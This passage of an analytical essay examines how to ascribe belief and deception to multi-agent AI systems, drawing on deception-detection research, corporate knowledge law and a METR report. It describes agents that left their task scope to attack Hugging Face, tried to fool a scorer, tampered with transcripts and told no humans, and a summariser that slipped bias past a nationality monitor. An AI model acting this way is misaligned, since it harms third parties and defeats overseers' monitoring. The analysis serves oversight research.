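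As before, the whole pipeline's view depends on whether the deployment tool followed the coordinator's summary or B's log. If it followed the summary, the chatbot's statement matched the pipeline's view, and the pipeline was mistaken even though one of its parts had the right answer. If it followed the log and held the change back, the pipeline acted on one view and gave the user another. This is closer to a lie, even though it did less harm, because honesty depends on whether a speaker's words match its beliefs.

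Lackey's tobacco company is an easier case, because its executives all believed what the company denied. In the pipeline, perhaps only B believes that the user refused permission, and B has no influence on what the chatbot tells her.

### What tests for deception assume

Researchers who test models for deception have to decide what the models believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This excludes mistakes and cases where a model states something it knows to be false without intending to deceive. So a researcher who labels an answer as deceptive is making claims about both the model's beliefs and its goals.

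The paper adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct in response to a threat. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably doing something similar. A poker player who bluffs is at the top of the scale because she chooses her action for its effect on her opponent's beliefs.

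An investigator can place a doubtful case on this scale by changing what the audience believes. A dog that whines as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door open. This simpler explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it. An engineer can test the coordinator the same way, by giving it B's log again and varying what the user already knows. If the coordinator leaves out the refusal even when the user has just read it, the omission probably isn't an attempt to mislead her. If it leaves out refusals only when she hasn't seen them and would stop the release if she did, deception is a much better explanation.

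Deception is harder to identify when two models produce the result together. The paper discusses a system that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. One instance of a model summarises each application, and another reads the summary and makes the decision. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that the model earned rewards for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise, so the decisions still depended on nationality.

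The summarising instance may have planned this or just acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. According to the paper, a habit is more likely because the model learned the task in such a narrow setting. If so, a detector looking for an intention to deceive would find none in the summarising instance, and probably none in the second instance, which may simply be responding to a critical summary. An investigator would have to compare the original applications with the final decisions to find the bias.

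The same thing can happen in the release pipeline without any training on biased data. Suppose B is instructed to put refusals under "notes", and the coordinator is instructed to leave notes out of summaries. A detector that reads the internal states of either the chatbot or the coordinator finds that the model believes what it says. A detector that reads B's states finds a belief that the user refused permission, but B has said nothing that contradicts this belief. All three readings are correct, and the user still receives a false statement.

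We therefore can't make a system honest just by making each of its components honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest agent as one that accurately reports its beliefs when someone asks about its environment. B, the coordinator and the chatbot could all meet this definition. The paper also distinguishes what an agent can observe when it makes a decision from what is latent, which the agent can at best infer. B can observe the user's refusal, but the refusal is latent for the coordinator, so the coordinator can be honest and still wrong about it.

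Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They describe an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same measurements, so they can check its answers about temperature, but they have no measurements of sunshine and can't directly check whether it was sunny. The developers hope that rewarding correct answers will teach the agent to report its best guess about everything. But the agent may instead learn to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the two policies produce the same answers in training, feedback can't favour one over the other.

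The theorem doesn't imply that such training always fails, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent. It does mean that good ratings for the coordinator's summaries don't prove the coordinator is honest. If the raters never open B's log, the coordinator can get top ratings for "all checks passed" whether or not it has read the refusal. A company could look for this problem by tracing each claim in a message back to the component that had the evidence for it. Tracing "all checks passed" would lead the engineer to A's test results and B's log, and she would find the conflict without reading any model's internal states. She would still need the experiment with the user's knowledge to learn whether the omission was deliberate.

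### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, Judge Bownes (1987) upheld a rule that adds together what a company's employees know. American banks had to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single payment. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, shortly after it received a subpoena.

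The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. Bownes approved the instruction. He reasoned that large companies divide up their knowledge and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all of it.

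This legal knowledge is much like distributed knowledge, since neither requires a group's members to communicate. Under the legal rule, the release pipeline knew that "All checks passed" was false, because B had recorded the refusal. But the trial judge told the jury that in such a case the bank "is deemed to know" the requirement. That wording fits a rule for holding companies responsible better than a discovery about a bank's mental state.

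The crime also required the bank to have broken the law willfully, and the court didn't add up employees' intentions in the same way. The jury had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The different treatment makes sense because two facts can together imply a third that neither implies alone, but two employees' innocent purposes don't add up to a guilty one. To judge indifference, the jury could consider whether the bank had told its staff about the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warning signs, all of which an investigator can learn from the organisation's conduct.

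The case may not have depended on combining anyone's knowledge. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Yet the jury acquitted Murphy, McDonough and a second head teller, and convicted only the bank. The verdicts fit the view that the bank knew something no employee fully knew, but they don't show that the jury reasoned this way. The decision also came from one regional appeals court and doesn't bind the others.

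Bownes was writing about employees, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a software company knows what is only in B's log. But his reason for the rule seems to apply. If a model's findings never counted as the company's knowledge, the company could avoid knowing about refusals by giving the permission check to a model instead of an employee. A court could also easily adapt the test for indifference by asking whether the company had checked that refusals reached its users, and what it did when somebody complained that one hadn't.

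### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, the same problem arose with hundreds of agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found ways to use a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

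Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, so they could often quote an agent's reasoning as evidence of its beliefs and motives. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and decided not to join in.

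METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the motives they found. A transcript could get several labels.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer (the software that graded the tasks), or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
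| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. The labels support this in aggregate, since they give the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures don't show that the group had a motive of its own, and they omit differences between agents. For example, one of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack in their tasks, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

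METR also ascribes to the board itself the belief that the scorer would read each agent's transcript and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. This was false, because OpenAI had no such check. The agents had found out within hours how to produce the correct answers, and could have passed by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to make those answers look legitimate.

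There is some reason to call this a corporate belief. It guided how the agents divided up the work, and it survived a change of organiser. When the agent that started the board ran low on budget, it sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments based on that assumption. The network in the release example would pass the replacement test in much the same way. The agents also corrected some of their shared views. When their working environments kept resetting, an early theory was that a lack of memory was the cause, but most agents gave it up after many reported resets without that problem.

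But the false belief about the scorer has a simpler explanation. METR traces the mistake to how agents understood the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which many of them had read. Since nearly all the agents were instances of one model, they could easily have made the same mistake separately and then confirmed it for one another. METR doesn't report how many agents held the belief, or whether any of them doubted it but went along with the others. An experimenter could learn more by giving a few agents good evidence that no such check existed, and seeing whether those agents persuaded the rest or worked around them.

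Some agents also risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run for such an experiment. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." We can explain this decision without a group goal, since the agent had come to think that its own chances were poor and that the others would benefit. Training may also have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. METR didn't investigate this.

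It is also unclear whom the agents were trying to deceive. At least 20 per cent showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The scorer didn't exist, but they were still attempting to deceive it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. One thought there was no user to tell, and another thought reporting wasn't its task. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority. People outside the group learned nothing from these agents, but we can't infer from this that the group had decided to keep the attack secret.

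This evidence has weaknesses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts chains of thought as a basis for labelling deception in current models, but says they may not be enough in future. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the ones METR found were only small, obvious tests. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without being caught.

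METR gives an example that closely resembles the release pipeline. One agent in the attack submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The transcript showed that the agent had been deceptive, but the AI reader's summary didn't make this clear, so anyone who read only the summary would have got the wrong idea. METR found no specific evidence that the reader did this on purpose. The investigators noticed the omission and corrected it in their report.

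### What a clear ascription states

When METR writes that the board believed something, readers can't tell whether "the board" means most of the agents, the main organisers or the content of the posts. A claim like this is much easier to check if it specifies the subject that has the attitude, the rule that combines the parts' states into that attitude, the evidence, and the action the attitude guides. The rule is unnecessary if the subject is a single component.

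Suppose the engineer investigating the release pipeline finds that the program cut off B's log just before the refusal. The coordinator treated the permission check as passed, and the change went live. She can then make four separate claims.

| Subject and attitude | Rule of combination | Evidence | Action guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| B judged that the user had not authorised the change | none needed | B's full log | B's entry in the log |
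| The coordinator judged that all checks had passed | none needed | its context and its reasoning | the summary |
| The pipeline treated the change as authorised | the coordinator's summary is final | the deployment tool's settings and the release | the release and the message to the user |
| The components together had the information that the message was false | add up what every component had | all the logs and the message | none |

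All four claims can be true. Someone who says "the system knew" may mean the last one, while someone who says "the system made a mistake" probably means the third. Once the engineer writes the claims out, these two people no longer disagree about what happened, though they may still disagree about whether the company should pay for the damage. The last claim would matter most to a court that extended Bownes's rule to software. If other users had already complained about missing refusals, the court might also find the company flagrantly indifferent.

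The company can now answer the user without using the word "system": "Our permission check found that you hadn't authorised this change. That result didn't reach the program that approves releases, so the change went live and we wrongly told you that every check had passed." It can fix the fault by letting the coordinator read the whole log. If the engineer had found the refusal in the coordinator's context, this repair wouldn't help, and she would have to test whether the coordinator leaves out refusals in order to mislead users.
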